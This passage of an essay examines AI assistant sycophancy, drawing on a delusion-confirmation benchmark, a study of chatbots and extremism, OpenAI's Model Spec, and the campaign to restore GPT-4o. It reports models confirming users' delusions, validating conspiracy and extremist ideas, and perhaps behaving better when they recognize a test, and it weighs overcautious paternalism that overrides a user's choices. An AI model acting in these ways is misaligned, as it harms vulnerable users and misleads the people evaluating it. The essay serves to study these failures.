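| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 0.59 | 2.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

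All these models are more than a year old, so the table is a poor guide to which assistant to use now. But it does show that models from the same period can respond very differently to identical messages. GPT-5 also confirmed delusions much less than GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company.

Au Yeung and colleagues conclude that the models strongly tended to perpetuate delusions rather than challenge them, but their results seem more mixed. Across all the replies they scored, the average was 0.91 and the standard deviation 0.88. Since the only possible scores were 0, 1 and 2, about 44 percent of replies challenged the delusion (0), 22 percent did neither (1), and 35 percent agreed with it or elaborated on it (2). That is still a bad result, because about a third of replies made the delusion worse, but the typical model was more inconsistent than reliably harmful.

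The models did significantly worse in the implicit conversations. They also confirmed grandiose delusions more than romantic ones, with averages of 1.13 and 0.74. This fits the idea that a flattering assistant has trouble resisting claims of special status, because agreeing with them also compliments the user.

The test has several weaknesses. A single clinician wrote and validated the conversations, and the judge was a small language model from one of the companies whose models were being tested. The simulated user also followed the script whatever the model wrote. A real person might have reconsidered after the second challenge, or stopped using the assistant, so the scores measure what models write but not how it affects the people who read it.

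OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and that an update on 3 October 2025 cut the replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. The company also introduced a test for emotional reliance. A relative reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If 10 percent of replies had fallen short before the update, between 2 and 3.5 percent still would. OpenAI also set the standards used to measure the improvement.

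### Design against prompts

Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) ran a more recent test from outside the companies. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, they sent ten chatbots and companions a series of messages about antisemitic, misogynistic and anti-migrant ideas, and rated about 1,800 replies for risk. The messages ranged from a first encounter with such ideas to plans for acting on them. The researchers work at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project.

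They concluded that the design of the model affected the risk more than the user's messages did. Arya, a chatbot from Gab.ai that they class as fringe, gave high-risk replies to 162 of the 180 messages it received, or 90 percent. Mainstream systems gave them to about one message in 30. Making the messages more extreme hardly changed the average risk.

This comparison depends on what the researchers chose to vary. They tested a very wide range of systems, including Arya, which behaved quite unlike the rest, and a narrow range of messages, all about extremism. If they had left out Arya and added requests for recipes, the messages would have seemed to matter more. But developers can choose how their systems respond to a message about a conspiracy, not who sends it, so comparing systems is still more useful to them than comparing messages.

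The results within the mainstream group are more relevant to ordinary assistants. Companions were riskier than general-purpose chatbots because they were more likely to validate users uncritically or emotionally. The higher-risk replies most often agreed with a conspiracy theory and less often incited violence directly. Many replies combined a correction with some validation, which a user could easily read as support. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations while recognizing where they might be heading.

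### Long conversations and recognizable tests

A good disposition is of little use if it lasts only a few replies. In Dukić and colleagues' test, the average risk score of mainstream systems, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Models also tended to stick with whatever kind of response they had adopted. An assistant that begins by accommodating a grievance is therefore likely to keep doing so, which is one more reason not to rely on it to review its own advice.

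The rise is only an eighth of the scale, and later messages differed from earlier ones, so conversation length may not explain all of it. But the conversations were short compared with the weeks that Torres and Brooks spent with ChatGPT. The results don't establish whether the risk would keep rising at the same rate over thousands of messages or level off.

Tests can also make a model's character look better than it is if the model recognizes them. Au Yeung and colleagues published their conversations and scoring code, which lets other researchers repeat the work, but developers may have trained later models on them. Models did better in the explicit conversations, where the user stated a delusion openly. The danger may have been easier to spot in these messages, but they also look more like a test than like something a real user is likely to write.

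OpenAI's current Model Spec contains a rule aimed at part of this problem. According to Mowshowitz, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task appears to be a simulation or an evaluation. Mowshowitz finds it strange that the rule mentions only side effects. A model that treats direct effects as unreal might comfort a real user properly and handle an obviously artificial one carelessly, or the reverse.

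A company can partly check for this by comparing test results with real use. If a model almost never confirms a delusion in tests but Sharma and colleagues' method finds many confirmations in its everyday conversations, the tests are probably too easy for the model to recognize or too unlike what users write. The comparison needs privacy protections, and only the company has the data.

### Warmth and the campaign for GPT-4o

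Some people fear that an assistant that resists all four mechanisms would be cold. There is some evidence that warmth and accuracy conflict. Companion chatbots, marketed as human-like company, validated extremist ideas more than general-purpose chatbots did, and training Bhattacharjee and colleagues' small models to be supportive made them slightly more agreeable. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* raises concerns about an assistant that combines validation of a user's opinions with apparent authority and apparent empathy.

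A cold assistant can also flatter, and Sun and Wang's results suggest that people are less suspicious of agreement when it comes without praise. Removing the warmth but leaving the agreement might therefore make flattery harder to notice. It is better to be kind about a person's situation and judge their claims independently, as OpenAI tries to do in its examples. An assistant can tell a frightened man it is sorry he is under stress without agreeing that the newscasters are watching him.

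Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the new Model Spec. OpenAI removed several passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, and described this as retiring guidance on style, but Mowshowitz thinks they were about more than style. A person who cares about a friend has a reason to tell her something unwelcome that someone who only wants a pleasant conversation lacks. If something similar is true of models, removing these values could weaken the motive for honesty. That isn't clear, though, and a rule against flattery may be enough without them.

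Users have objected to changes in a model's character more forcefully than critics have, most visibly in the campaign that persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Their case deserves an answer, because a company that says it respects users' judgment had removed something they valued based on its own view of what was good for them, and some of them had no one else to talk to.

The users' protests don't show that GPT-4o was good for them, because people would also miss an assistant that flattered or misled them. But these users weren't necessarily deluded, and many probably missed a style of conversation that did them no harm. OpenAI could have addressed much of the objection by giving users notice and by keeping the manner they liked while changing how readily the model agreed.

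The protests also reveal a commercial problem, because people who can choose between assistants often pick the more flattering one. A developer that trains its assistant to be more independent may lose customers to competitors that don't, and those customers may be the ones who most need an independent opinion.

### When correction becomes paternalism

An assistant that keeps correcting people can also fail to respect their judgment. Adults are entitled to make bad decisions, and the assistant may be wrong about which decisions are bad. The woman might have good reasons for leaving that she doesn't want to type out. If the assistant keeps asking for them, it is putting its judgment above hers, which these dispositions are supposed to prevent.

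In a passage of its current Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that optimizes for immediate approval, but also against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to information she has overlooked or to more time to think. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people that they are making a mistake and then letting them make it.

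That seems right for an email, and for most of what people ask. It also respects the person's independence more than refusing to help, because she hears the objection and still decides. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The 2025 version included a harder example, in which a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. OpenAI wanted the assistant to suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one, and counted just listing flights as a violation. Plenty of healthy people book sudden trips on little sleep, and a flight to Iceland is usually harmless. If OpenAI's preferred reply is justified at all, it is because mania affects the judgment that the assistant would otherwise defer to.

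The opposite mistake is to withhold an opinion that a user has good reason to want. When OpenAI rejected "Honestly? Yes" as an answer to the question about breaking up, it ruled out a guess based on one sentence. But if the user had described years of violence, an assistant that still insisted that only she could decide would be using her autonomy as an excuse not to give an opinion. A useful answer would say plainly that she is in danger, explain why, and tell her who can help her leave safely.

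A reasonable test is whether the assistant has given the user something she can weigh. "Have you considered that he texted at noon?" gives her a fact. If the assistant asks "Are you sure you should be making this decision?", she has only the assistant's doubt to go on, and if she gives way to it, she has deferred to the assistant again.

### Honesty that earns too much trust

The four dispositions might also lead the woman to trust the assistant too much. An assistant that criticizes her plans, admits what it doesn't know and recommends other sources will look like an unusually trustworthy adviser, so she may trust it more than she trusted the flatterer and follow its advice further.

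Some of that extra trust would be earned. Imagine an assistant that gets 20 percent of coding questions wrong. It attaches a warning to 80 percent of its wrong answers and, out of caution, to 10 percent of its right ones. Of 100 answers, 76 carry no warning, and 72 of those are right. That is about 95 percent, so the woman is sensible to rely on an answer without a warning.

The warnings can mislead her if she assumes they are equally reliable on other subjects. Suppose that on questions about relationships the assistant is wrong 40 percent of the time. It detects and warns about only a fifth of its mistakes, and it also attaches warnings to 10 percent of its right answers. An answer without a warning is then right only 63 percent of the time. She has learned from her code to expect such answers to be right 95 percent of the time, so the assistant's honesty about code has made her more credulous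 about its advice on her marriage. An assistant could avoid this by telling her that its warnings are less reliable on some subjects, but it would first have to identify the subjects on which it misses its own mistakes.

Referrals can also backfire. A user who hears "ask your sister too" may take it as a sign of the assistant's good character and never call her sister. A developer that measured only whether its assistant made referrals would count this as a success. To catch the failure, it would also have to check whether users followed the referrals and whether they ever came back with a different opinion.

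This is a reason to build the dispositions so that they give the user a way to judge for herself. If the assistant shows her how to place a test order, she can check the next repair without asking it. If it helps her write down what would change her mind about the lease, she can compare that list with what her husband does over the next two weeks. A flattering assistant would still be worse, because she would trust it for worse reasons and it would be wrong more often.
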